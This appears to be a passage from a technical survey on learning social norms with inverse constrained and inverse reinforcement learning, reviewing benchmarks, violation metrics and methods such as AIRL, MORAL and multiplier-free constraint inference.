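The highway task is more like social life. Liu and colleagues built it from highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which they cut into 3,041 scenes. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a scene and gives the agent control of one car, at a speed calculated from the recording. The other cars follow their recorded paths. The agent observes only its immediate surroundings and must reach its destination without leaving the road, colliding or running out of time.

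The benchmark's speed and distance limits do not come from real drivers' unwritten norms. Liu and colleagues first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to the legal limits in most countries. But the recorded motorways had no speed limit, and in many scenes the car was already going faster than 35 m/s when the agent took over, so the agent broke the rule whatever it did. They settled on 40 m/s (144 km/h).

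They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 m. The 60 m limit most resembled a real norm, since at highD's average speed of about 30 m/s it matches the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. But even agents that knew the rule drove badly under these limits, and often left the road to keep their distance. They therefore settled on 20 m, which is a gap of only two-thirds of a second at the same speed.

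The final limits have a similar problem. Baert and colleagues observed that the agent's car sometimes starts a scene already breaking them. No method can reach zero violations in those scenes, and even their expert, which they trained with the true constraints, could not. A violation rate from this task therefore means little without the expert's rate for comparison.

The starting states come from the recordings, so if a scene begins with a violation, the human driver was breaking the supposed rule. Nobody has shown that motorway drivers generally keep to the 20 m or 40 m/s limits and demand the same of others, as Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm requires. The human drivers appear only as background traffic and don't supply the demonstrations. Their cars follow recorded paths, so they can't respond to the agent by braking, honking or objecting in any other way.

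### Moving the rule to another body

To see whether a learned constraint can be reused, Baert and colleagues repeated a transfer test that Malik, Anwar and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The test uses the cost function learned from the ant to train two other agents, each with its own task reward. One is an ant with two of its four legs disabled. The other is a point robot that earns reward for moving anticlockwise in a circle, 10 units from where it started. This circle crosses the ant's wall at x = −3, so the task reward gives the point robot an incentive to break the constraint.

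This changes the agent's body and, for the point robot, the task, but the wall stays in the same place. Qadri and colleagues found that a learned constraint includes the demonstrator's stopping distance, which suggests that success here depends partly on how similarly the agents move. Social norms often require a harder kind of transfer, because a robot that moves to another library finds different rooms and possibly different rules about them.

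### Tasks closer to social life

In a *shared-resource game*, several agents draw on a common stock, such as fish in a lake. Each gains by taking more, but the stock runs out if they all do, so they need a norm of restraint. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates a society of language-model agents that gather plants, hunt prey together and talk about it. Each agent can see the others' recent actions and "moral type". The simulation is meant to study how morality evolves, not to test whether a learner has recovered a known rule. Li and colleagues' simulated cafés and shops suit that test better, because the researchers know the hidden rule and can count violations. However, the results described earlier are for language models, not ICRL.

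*Social robot navigation* means moving among pedestrians without disturbing or endangering them. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a robot to avoid collisions with constrained reinforcement learning, and uses estimates of the robot's uncertainty to guide its behaviour. The paper also tests the method on a real robot. Avoiding collisions is a safety requirement that the designers supplied, so it is closer to the ant's wall than to a norm about personal space.

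In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024) infer reward functions from how people pass, swerve and weave around one another in real crowds. Much of this behaviour probably reflects unwritten conventions, so these data are more relevant to social norms than anything in the ICRL benchmark. However, the method doesn't infer a separate constraint. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses reward learning.

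*Text games* cover a much wider range of rules. In a choose-your-own-adventure game, the player reads about a situation and picks one of several options. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) recommends these games because language can represent ethical situations with some nuance. An agent trained only to make progress will often choose an immoral option if that helps it advance.

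Jiminy Cricket, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, is a suite of text adventures for testing whether agents behave morally. MACHIAVELLI, from Pan and colleagues in 2023, has 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The available actions have labels for game points, power-seeking, harm to other characters and 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing, trespassing and unfairness. Many of these categories correspond to real social norms, but the labels are based on the benchmark designers' definitions, which may differ from what the characters in a story would expect of one another.

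Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested several agents on ten of the MACHIAVELLI games. One has an "artificial conscience", a network that predicts harm and lowers the value of harmful actions during training. Their own method, *policy shaping*, leaves a trained agent as it is and mixes its action probabilities with those of an ethics classifier:

> π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

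At α = 0 the agent plays as before, and at α = 1 the classifier makes every choice.

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 |
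| LLaMA 2 7B with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that policy shaping produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience. At α = 0.5, policy shaping has only slightly fewer total violations (100 against 106) and loses more than 40% of the points. Its results for single categories look much better, with a killing score of 50 at α = 1, against 102 for the artificial conscience. But each shaped agent specialises in avoiding one category, while a single agent with a conscience has to avoid them all. When steering made agents kill less, they also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative to killing in the games is often a milder wrong.

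LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, scored about as many points as random choice, so its results are weak evidence about whether a current model could win the game while keeping to the rules.

Other recent papers use the same games for different purposes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) runs a small language model, OLMo-1B, on MACHIAVELLI to study what an agent would have done under other circumstances. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an agent rates each MACHIAVELLI action for its value in the game, while overseers rate it on ethical grounds. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) gives agents different personalities and has them play Jiminy Cricket.

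No published ICRL study appears to use either suite. In the closest work, *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) learn both a reward and constraints from text examples of good and bad behaviour. They tested this on their own text-based navigation task, where the agent has to avoid changing danger zones. As in the gridworlds, the rule still restricts where the agent can go.

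An ICRL test on MACHIAVELLI seems feasible. The games already have a task reward, and researchers could generate demonstrations with an agent that avoids every action with a particular label, such as stealing. They could then hide the labels from the learner and use them to check the constraint it inferred.

### How to count a violation

The *per-episode* violation rate is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks the rule at least once. Liu and colleagues use it, as does *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints on the order of events. The *per-step* rate, which Baert and colleagues use, is the share of time steps at which the agent is breaking the rule.

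The two versions can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose two policies each run for 100 episodes of 100 steps:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 10 | 40 |
| Violating steps in each of those episodes | 50 | 1 |
| Per-episode rate | 10% | 40% |
| Per-step rate | 5% | 0.4% |

Policy A's violation rate is a quarter of B's when counted by episode but more than twelve times B's when counted by step. If the rule is to keep out of the reading room, A usually stays out but occasionally goes in and remains there, while B often goes just inside the door and leaves at once. Which is worse depends on whether people in the room mind more about how often the robot interrupts them or how long it stays. For a rule against opening other people's post, the per-episode rate makes more sense, because a single step does all the damage.

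Baert and colleagues also end each evaluation episode at the first violation. If they calculate the per-step rate on these shortened episodes, it depends mainly on how early the violation occurs. If every violation in the example begins at step 51, each affected episode has one violating step out of 51. The average rates become 0.2% for A and 0.8% for B, which puts A ahead on the per-step rate as well.

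A violation rate can also be misleading on its own, since a robot that never leaves its charging station has a rate of zero. Papers therefore report some measure of reward as well. *Feasible reward* is the reward an agent collects in an episode up to its first violation. Liu and colleagues define it this way in their text, but their captions describe it as the reward from episodes without any violation. If an agent first breaks the rule on its last step, nearly all of the episode's reward counts under the first definition and none under the second.

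Stopping the reward count at a violation can favour an agent that breaks the rule sooner. In Baert and colleagues' grid, an agent that reaches the goal in 12 steps without a violation scores −10. One that enters a forbidden square on its third step scores −3, because the episode ends before more steps can lower its score. The baseline with the highest reward on that grid also had the most violations, and this scoring rule may be part of the reason.

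### Conditions of a fair test

A fair comparison gives every method the same information about the reward, the same policy optimiser and the same tuning effort. It also repeats training with enough random seeds to report an interval, and tests the methods on a changed task.

When ICRL beats ordinary IRL or imitation learning, this may be because only ICRL was given the task reward. *ILCL* reduces the imbalance by giving its IRL baselines additional features related to the reward. A stricter test would give every method the full task reward, as reward correction allows.

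The policy optimiser matters because a method has to enforce a rule as well as learn it. Most methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark enforce the learned constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. Generative adversarial constraint learning (GACL), an imitation method adapted as a baseline, adds a penalty to the reward instead. If GACL scores badly, it may have learned the wrong rule or enforced the right one poorly, and the score does not show which.

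*MetaAct* (2026) shows how to isolate a single difference between language-model agents in simulated environments. It varies only whether a lesson becomes written advice to the model or an executable check that restricts its actions. The language model, record of past failures, test cases, number of actions allowed and procedure for updating lessons stay the same.

Liu and colleagues used the same settings for all their algorithms to be fair, but this can still favour one method, because a value that suits one may handicap another. When Baert and colleagues raised the weight on randomness in their own method from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the swimmer's per-step violation rate fell from 33% to 0.2%. At 0.001 it rose again to 12%. A researcher who tuned this weight for one method and left a rival at its default could easily produce a difference of that size.

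A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Liu and colleagues used five seeds for the robot tasks and three for the highway tasks, while Baert and colleagues used ten for both. If three runs of one method had violation rates of 14%, 24% and 34%, the average would be 24%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 49%. Ten runs with the same average and spread would narrow it to roughly 17% to 31%.

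A significance test for comparing methods should measure how much results vary when each method is retrained. Liu and colleagues instead compared 100 runs of the trained policies for one seed at a time, then averaged the p-values over the seeds. This can show that particular trained policies differ, but it is weak evidence that the same method would win again after retraining. On the highway distance task, they marked the difference between two methods' feasible rewards, 4.60 and 3.84, as statistically significant, although the standard deviations were above 11.

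A changed task is necessary because overcaution may not lower an agent's score on the original one. *ILCL* uses changed versions of three tasks, with 10, 4 and 4 new environments respectively. In each new environment, the researchers trained a policy under the learned constraint and ran it 1,000 times from varying starts or towards varying goals. For the delivery robot, a good changed task would be to deliver a parcel to the far side of the courtyard, with the reading room still offering a shortcut. The robot would fail to deliver the parcel if it had wrongly learned to avoid the courtyard, and it would drive through the reading room if it had learned nothing about that room.

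## Learning norms as rewards

Unlike ICRL, reward learning does not require a known task reward. It fits a reward function to the demonstrations, then trains an agent on that function, either alone or combined with a task reward that the designers wrote.

### Fitting a reward to behaviour

Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same model of route choice as Scobee and Sastry, but it searches for the reward R instead of taking it as given. It gives the reward function adjustable weights θ and chooses the weights that make the N demonstrations most likely:

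> maximise over θ:  R_θ(ξ₁) + … + R_θ(ξ_N) − N ln Z(θ)

Subtracting the Z term, which sums over all possible trajectories as before, stops the algorithm from improving the objective by simply giving everything a high reward. The procedure is:

1. Start with a guess at the reward function.
2. Work out how often people with that reward would visit each state.
3. Compare these predictions with the demonstrations.
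4. Raise the reward for whatever the demonstrators do more often than predicted, and lower it for whatever they do less often.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the predictions match, then train an agent on the result.

Suppose the reward has one weight on the number of steps walked and another on entering the reading room, and both start at zero. The model then predicts that half of all people will cut through the room, making the average trip 8 steps. All the demonstrators take the 10-step corridor. They walk 2 more steps than predicted and enter the room 0.5 fewer times per trip, so the algorithm raises the step weight four times as fast as it lowers the room weight. That ratio stays the same throughout training.

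The learned reward mostly favours walking further. It sends the robot round by the corridor, as intended, but it would send the robot through the reading room in a building where that was the longer route. If the step weight is fixed at its true value of −1, the algorithm can no longer explain the detour as a preference for walking further, so it has to lower the room weight until the penalty outweighs the shortcut's 4-point lead. This is reward correction, and it needs the same information about the task as ICRL.

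Maximum-entropy IRL also has practical limits. Biancacci (2022) points out in *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas* that it requires the environment's transition probabilities and hand-designed features, and that counting expected visits to each state becomes infeasible when there are very many states.

### The adversarial version

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids the sum over trajectories by training two neural networks against each other. One is the agent's policy π. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a given step came from a demonstrator:

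> D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) )

The function f is the learned reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D is high for the demonstrators' steps and low for the policy's.
3. Train the policy on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − ln π(a|s).

The second term in that reward is a bonus for randomness. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the demonstrators' behaviour from the policy's, and D is ½ everywhere. Then f equals the logarithm of the policy's action probabilities, so it may describe what the demonstrators did in one environment without capturing anything that applies in another. According to Biancacci, AIRL was designed to prevent this by splitting f into a reward term and another term that absorbs the effects of the environment's dynamics.

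### Adding a norm to a given goal

The simplest way to use a learned norm is to add it to a task reward. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a policy to maximise the expected total of

> w ( f(s, a) − ln π(a|s) ) + (1 − w) r(s, a)

where r is the given reward and w sets how much the demonstrations count. The test was a simulated burning warehouse. The agent earned its task reward by spending time on one particular square, which could stand for calling the fire brigade, while lost workers wandered about and needed the agent to reach them within 100 steps. Ten human demonstrations showed the agent heading for the workers and ignoring the square.

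With w = 0.1, the agent did both. Peschl calls the results preliminary, reports them only in a chart and compares them with no other method, so they mainly show that the mixture can work. The demonstrations also made the problem easier, because the people in them ignored the task and the learned reward could therefore contain little except the norm. A recording of somebody at work would contain both the task and the norm.

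Helping lost workers is an obligation, and obligations are easy to express as rewards. A cost function would have to penalize the agent for every step on which somebody remained lost. But the algorithm treats "rescue people" exactly as it would treat a second goal, and the test would be the same if nobody expected the agent to help.

### Several demonstrators and a few questions

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, extended the approach to demonstrators who care about different things. Their method, multi-objective reinforced active learning, first runs AIRL separately on each demonstrator's recordings. It divides each learned reward by the average total that a policy imitating that demonstrator would collect, so that none of them dominates because of its scale. Then it learns how to weight them, along with any task reward, by asking someone to compare pairs of trajectories:

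1. Start with all non-negative weightings, up to a maximum size, equally likely.
2. Train the policy on the rewards under the current average weighting.
3. From the trajectories this produces, choose the pair whose comparison would rule out the most weightings whichever way the answer went.
4. Ask which of the two is better, update the probabilities and return to step 2.

The update assumes that people usually choose the higher-scoring trajectory but sometimes choose the other. If A scores 1 point more than B under a person's weighting, the model gives that person a 73% chance of choosing A.

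In the first test, which resembles the warehouse, six people were lost on a 6-by-6 grid and the agent earned its task reward by standing at a fire extinguisher. The demonstrations came from a trained agent this time, and a program answered the questions, always choosing the option that saved more people and breaking ties by time at the extinguisher. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. Even with 1,000 comparisons, a rival method that learns a single reward network from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people but scored only 12.3 for the fire.

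The competing method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, so Peschl and colleagues gave it 975 extra comparisons to compensate. The result therefore shows that a known task reward and 50 demonstrations helped more than the extra comparisons. Peschl and colleagues did not test MORAL against ICRL or imitation.

In the second test, the agent had 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles. One demonstrator helped people and another cleaned, and both walked around vases that broke when stepped on. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and the trained agents usually came close to it. Agents with more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because breaking them did not affect the delivery reward.

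The competing method did worse here too, but the comparison favored MORAL because the competing method could at best match it. The questions didn't mention vases, so the researchers trained the competing method to prefer trajectories whose results resembled those MORAL had already achieved.

The researchers also tried to corrupt the agent by answering all 25 questions in favour of whichever trajectory broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both demonstrators' rewards discouraged breakage and no weighting of the two could encourage it. This protection only works if every reward in the mixture discourages the behaviour, and they left the delivery reward out of this experiment.

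Real people would also answer less consistently than a program. When 10% of the answers were random, the agents' results moved sharply away from the desired ratios. However, carefully chosen questions with 30% random answers still gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with no random answers.

### Norms that apply only in some situations

MORAL uses one weighting for all situations, but many norms apply only in some. For example, a waiter should approach a guest whose glass is empty but leave the next guest alone. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020), learn a separate reward function for each norm and one for the task. They also train a network that divides the total weight among these reward functions according to the situation. The algorithm fits the reward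 functions and the network together to make the demonstrators' actions as likely as possible.

This saves computation because the agent never has to predict how the context will change. If each of ten guests may or may not want a drink, there are 1,024 possible contexts. Adding these to the state multiplies the computation in each planning iteration by the square of that number, or about a million. With separate rewards, computation grows only in proportion to the number of reward functions, perhaps eleven here. The method assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the context, which is doubtful when serving a guest changes whether the guest wants service.

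Guo and colleagues tested the new method on a simulated cocktail party and on a supply car following a marathon runner. The car should go to a supply point if the runner stops there for a break and keep away if the runner passes through. They compared the method with three standard IRL algorithms, including maximum-entropy IRL. With one guest or one supply point, all four algorithms learned to help whenever they should. But maximum-entropy IRL and one of the other standard algorithms kept disturbing the runner when no help was needed, while the new method never did.

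With five supply points, they compared their method only with Bayesian IRL, because the other two methods had become too slow. Given the same 500 demonstrations, Bayesian IRL helped less often than their method and did not learn to distinguish the two situations. At the party with five guests, both methods succeeded. The benefit of separate rewards therefore seems to depend on the task. The size of that benefit is hard to judge because the paper reports most of these results as curves.

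### Recovering a norm about property

Biancacci chose a norm closer to a real social institution. Two agents pick apples on a 17-by-17 grid, and an apple is more likely to grow back when others remain nearby. Without a norm, the agents often stripped every tree, so nothing grew back and the episode ended. The norm divides the grid into private halves, so neither agent loses anything by leaving apples for later.

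The demonstrators were agents that could move only within their own half. Biancacci trained a reward function to distinguish their steps from random ones, then trained a new agent on it from scratch, instead of alternating between the two as AIRL normally does. The number of apples taken from the wrong half fell to zero. The agent also learned to leave enough apples for the supply to last, even when the demonstrators had not done so. When the demonstrators harvested sustainably, the agent picked from a single tree, which followed the norm but was far from the best policy.

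In another run, the new agent started with a policy that already picked apples well but ignored the boundary. It struggled to learn the norm within 100 episodes, and starting from scratch worked better. This matters for adding norms to agents that already do their jobs, although one run of one algorithm is weak evidence.

Biancacci then tried to extract the norm from the reward. She learned a second reward function from an agent that ignored the boundary and subtracted one function from the other. She labelled steps where the difference was large as violations and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier was 90% accurate on the test set. A randomly acting agent committed considerably fewer violations when it used the classifier to reject suspect actions.

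The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the labels came from the subtraction and many were wrong. The method also couldn't distinguish a norm against taking the other agent's apples from one against entering its half, because the demonstrators did neither. Biancacci's more detailed error count excluded steps that only crossed the boundary. None of these experiments included a rival method.

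### One reward for drivers who disagree

MORAL requires recordings labelled by demonstrator. Traffic data rarely have such labels, and drivers differ in how readily they give way. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026) used an IRL algorithm to fit a single reward to demonstrations drawn equally from three simulated drivers at a junction without traffic lights. One driver weighed only its own progress, one only its effect on others, and one both equally.

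The algorithm, IQ-Learn, learns a function Q that estimates the long-term value of each action and derives the reward from it, so it needs no discriminator. In a small gridworld, the agent it produced always stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when the road was clear. The results from a more realistic simulator, as percentages of episodes, were:

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
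|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish demonstrator | 29 | 70 | 1 |
| Balanced demonstrator | 25 | 54 | 21 |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| One reward fitted to all three | 18 | 24 | 58 |
| Steered towards selfish | 29 | 55 | 16 |
| Steered towards balanced | 23 | 46 | 32 |
| Steered towards altruistic | 11 | 1 | 88 |

A single reward learned from the combined data of three demonstrators produced an agent that drove more hesitantly than the demonstrators did on average. The agent arrived in only 24% of episodes, while the demonstrators, which were programs standing in for human drivers, averaged 41%.

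Koev's remedy lets the designer choose a balance between self-interest and consideration, then pulls the learned reward towards that balance. A hand-written formula scores consideration, adding points when the agent slows down while others approach the junction and subtracting points when it forces them to brake. The last three rows of the table show the effect on three agents, which learned from the same recordings but behave very differently.

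Koev emphasises that the agent steered towards balance collided less often than the balanced demonstrator (23% against 25%). But it also arrived less often and had more collisions per arrival (0.50 against 0.46), so the lower collision rate may come from crossing less. The altruistic version hardly ever crossed.

The steering adds what the data lacked, and most of the social content of the final policy comes from the designer's formula. This is reasonable if people can write down what counts as considerate but not how to drive. However, it gives up on learning the norm from behaviour, and the designer has to rewrite the formula for each type of junction.

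### The case against rewards

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised the growing reliance on IRL to guarantee ethical AI. They argued that people and machines can coordinate and reason morally together only if the machine can also represent norms explicitly. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) restated the argument as three claims about reward functions and added a fourth about conflicting norms.

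**Rewards miss norms that extend over time.** A standard reward can't penalise leaving a shop without paying unless the state records the payment. The cost function in a CMDP has the same limitation, so this objection also applies to ordinary ICRL. Separate reward components don't help, because each is limited in the same way. Preference questions, as MORAL uses them, don't help either. A person comparing two trajectories may notice that one shopper never paid, but the algorithm can use the answer only to reweight sums of single-step rewards. Designers can add the missing history to the state if they know in advance what to record.

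**Rewards are hard to interpret.** In the reading-room example, the learned reward combined a small penalty for entering with a large bonus for walking. If the robot went through the room, its designers could tell from the total reward that this route scored higher, but not whether the robot had broken a norm, or which one.

Splitting the reward into separate components is the natural response, and it helps to the extent that each component corresponds to one norm. Guo and colleagues' method comes closest, since its network indicates which reward function applies at each moment. However, they tested only how the agent behaved, not whether people could match each component to a norm. MORAL has one component per demonstrator. Its two learned rewards both discourage breaking vases, but neither is specifically about vases, so if the agent broke one, nobody could trace the mistake to a particular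 component. Biancacci's subtraction isolates a norm in a world with only one. With several norms, she expects it to separate obligations from prohibitions but not to distinguish individual norms.

**Rewards may not carry over to new environments.** The evidence here favours the critics. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained a new policy on rewards AIRL had learned, and concluded that those rewards were tied to the states the original policy had visited. Their environments placed people and objects at random, so the agents could cope with new layouts, but nobody tested a learned reward in a different kind of environment.

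A change in the norm raises a similar problem. Suppose the library opens the reading room to robots. Designers using a single learned reward would have to collect new demonstrations and learn the reward again, whereas separate components would let them delete the one about the reading room, if it exists. In MORAL they could discard the cleaning demonstrator and ask 25 new questions, but they could not drop the rule about vases without replacing both demonstrators, because preference questions can change how much a component counts but can't remove part of it. In either case the agent needs retraining, which Biancacci's experiment suggests may be slow if the agent has to unlearn a habit.

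**A single reward hides conflicts.** Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that when a demonstrator's norms contradict each other, IRL produces one reward that may be a compromise between them. Koev's results support a similar claim about conflicts between people, and indicate that the compromise can be worse than most of the demonstrators' own behavior.

MORAL is the best answer to this claim. It keeps the demonstrators' rewards separate and has a person choose between the trade-offs they allow, so the conflict stays visible until someone resolves it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm also weights norms against one another, but each norm is a separate logical statement that people can read. However, MORAL relies on the choices of a single person, who may not share the priorities of the people the agent will work among.

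## Whether a learned penalty can replace a learned constraint

Reward correction and ICRL start from the same information. Reward correction gives the agent a penalty for breaking the norm, which it can offset by earning reward elsewhere, while ICRL requires the agent to keep violations within a set limit, however much reward it gives up. A penalty is simpler to train, and on the original task it can produce exactly the same behaviour as a constraint. Researchers disagree about what happens when the task changes.

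### Absorbing the multiplier

Kim and colleagues' version of ICRL solves three nested problems. The innermost finds the best policy for a given cost function and multiplier, the middle one adjusts the multiplier, and the outermost revises the cost function. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the middle problem is unnecessary.

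In the reading-room example, a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 5 takes 5 points off the shortcut's reward, and so does a cost of 5 with no multiplier. Ordinary constrained learning needs the multiplier because the cost function is already fixed. An algorithm that learns the cost function can learn a cost of the right size instead.

The theorem compares two games, using the same notation as before:

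> with a multiplier:  max over C and λ ≥ 0, min over π:  J(π_E, R − λC) − J(π, R − λC)
>
> without one:  max over C, min over π:  J(π_E, R − C) − J(π, R − C)

It requires the class of allowed cost functions to be closed under scaling, which means that if C is in the class, so is λC for every λ ≥ 0. The proof then has two steps:

1. The first game allows λ = 1, which turns it into the second. Its maximum is therefore at least as high.
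2. Take any C and λ in the first game. The function λC is also in the class, so the second game can use it directly and reach the same value. Its maximum is therefore at least as high too.

The two maxima must be equal, and any solution of one game gives a solution of the other.

The scaling condition rules out the network that Anwar and colleagues used, because its costs always lie between 0 and 1. If the cost of entering the reading room is at most 1, the shortcut still scores at least 13, compared with 10 for the corridor, and only a multiplier can make the penalty large enough. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use a network with an unbounded output.

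The second part of the theorem states that an ordinary IRL algorithm can solve the ICRL problem if the cost functions are weighted sums of fixed features, with weights of either sign. This class of functions contains −C whenever it contains C, so some of its "costs" are bonuses. The second part therefore doesn't directly cover costs that can never be negative, although the first part does.

Dropping the multiplier also loses Kim and colleagues' theoretical guarantee about behaviour. The guarantee requires a bounded class of cost functions, and a class closed under scaling is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that such guarantees often fail anyway with neural networks.

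The theorem does not determine the size of the penalty. In the reading-room example, every penalty of 4 or more makes the corridor at least as good as the shortcut, and all of them solve the game equally well. Penalties of 5 and 500 are equivalent on this task but can lead to very different behaviour on another.

### How the simpler method performed

Hugessen and colleagues built two versions. The basic one trains a policy on R − C and raises the cost wherever the policy goes more often than the demonstrators did. It clips costs to between 0 and 20. This strictly breaks the scaling condition, but the method also rescales the rewards so that larger costs should not be necessary.

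The full version replaces the clipping with a softer limit on negative costs and discourages the network from assigning any cost to the demonstrators' behaviour. It also uses separate networks to predict future reward and future cost. The reward stays fixed during training but the learned cost keeps changing, so the algorithm periodically resets the last layer of the cost predictor to help it adapt.

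They tested both versions on the five robot tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five seeds and 5 million training steps per run. They compared their method mainly with MECL, the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' ICRL algorithm, which has a Lagrange multiplier, and also with GACL. For each measure, they combined the results from the five tasks and calculated the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of the runs and the average shortfall from a target score.

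| Comparison | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version against MECL | Generally higher, not always significantly | Lower, significant on 3 of 4 statistics |
| Basic version against GACL | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| Full version against MECL | Higher, significant on 4 of 4 | Lower, significant on 3 of 4 |
| Full version against GACL | Higher, significant on 3 of 4 | Lower, significant on 3 of 4 |

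The results for single tasks are less clear because they varied a lot between seeds. On three of the five tasks, at least one version of the new method collected more feasible reward than MECL, with non-overlapping confidence intervals, and had a similar violation rate. On the other two, the intervals overlapped for both measures. Picking the best of five versions for each task makes the new method look somewhat better than it is.

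Most of the improvement from the basic to the full version came from replacing the clipping. Neither separate predictors nor resets helped alone, and together they helped only slightly. In another test on the half-cheetah with some rule-breaking demonstrations, MECL again had no significant advantage over the full version.

A larger problem is that the methods used different policy optimisers. MECL and GACL used PPO, while the new method used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. SAC might have given the new method an advantage unrelated to the multiplier.

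Hugessen and colleagues tried to check this by building an ICRL algorithm with SAC. They tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, and none worked well across the five tasks. The SAC version did worse than Liu and colleagues' PPO version, so this was not a fair test of ICRL either. Kim and colleagues had made a similar algorithm work with SAC, but they used several training aids, including periods of behavioural cloning, that Hugessen and colleagues left out.

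Hugessen and colleagues show in their experiments that an algorithm can learn these rules well without a multiplier, though they do not claim that the penalty method is always better. They tuned only one setting per task, the learning rate of the cost network, and chose between two values. Needing so little tuning is a practical advantage when applying the method to a new problem.

### A rule with a price

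Suppose the delivery robot has learned a penalty of 5 for entering the reading room. The shortcut now scores 14 − 5 = 9 and the corridor 10, so the robot stays out. Then its owners decide that deliveries are too slow and raise the price of each step from 1 to 3:

| | Shortcut, 6 steps | Corridor, 10 steps | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step, no penalty | 14 | 10 | Shortcut |
| 1 per step, penalty of 5 | 9 | 10 | Corridor |
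| 3 per step, penalty of 5 | −3 | −10 | Shortcut |
| 3 per step, hard constraint | Not allowed | −10 | Corridor |

The shortcut saves 4 steps, so it scores higher if each step deducts more than 1.25 points. Changing the building can have the same effect. If work in the corridor lengthened that route to 12 steps, with the original deduction per step, it would score 8, and the robot would go through the reading room, which scores 9.

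A larger penalty would still have worked after both changes, but the training procedure is unlikely to produce one. It raises the penalty for entering the room only while the robot enters more often than people do, so the penalty stops growing once it is just large enough to keep the robot out.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with two paths. In the original environment, one path scores 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other, which the expert takes, scores 1. To explain this choice, the algorithm learns a correction of −1 − β for the unsafe state, where β is any positive number.

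With β = 0.5, the unsafe path scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after correction, less than the safe path's 1. In the new environment, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The corrected scores are 1 and 0.5, so the agent takes the unsafe path, which a hard constraint would still forbid.

Another example uses a small grid where future rewards are discounted. The agent chooses between going up into the unsafe square and stepping right to go round it. With a reward of 10 at the goal and a correction of −3, going up is worth 1.9 and going right about 2.4. Doubling the goal reward and making movement less reliable in four squares changes these values to 6.8 and about 4.0.

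### What the constraint guarantees

Yue and colleagues prove that under a hard constraint, a sufficiently accurate learned cost function prevents certain violations in the new environment. The guarantee covers any action that, in both the old and new environments, would earn more reward than the expert's choice. They assume that the experts in both environments do as well as the rules allow, so such an action must be forbidden in both. The algorithm gives it a positive cost, and a budget of zero rules out any action with a positive cost.

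The reading-room shortcut meets these conditions because it is better than the corridor at either value. Crossing the courtyard does not meet them, because it would never have helped the demonstrators. The guarantee therefore covers only forbidden actions that would help in both the old and new tasks.

Yue and colleagues prove that a reward correction that works perfectly in the old environment can make the agent choose a forbidden action in a new one, and they give conditions under which this happens. Roughly, the change of environment must raise the value of the forbidden action more than that of the alternatives, by enough to cancel the lead that the correction gave the alternatives.

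Yue and colleagues also bound how much performance a transferred cost function can lose. The bound tightens as the learned cost becomes more accurate and as the two environments respond more similarly to the agent's actions. It assumes that the true rule is the same in both environments and that every permitted state gets some visits. They do not compare this loss with that of reward correction, because they treat safety as a precondition.

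### How many samples each method needs

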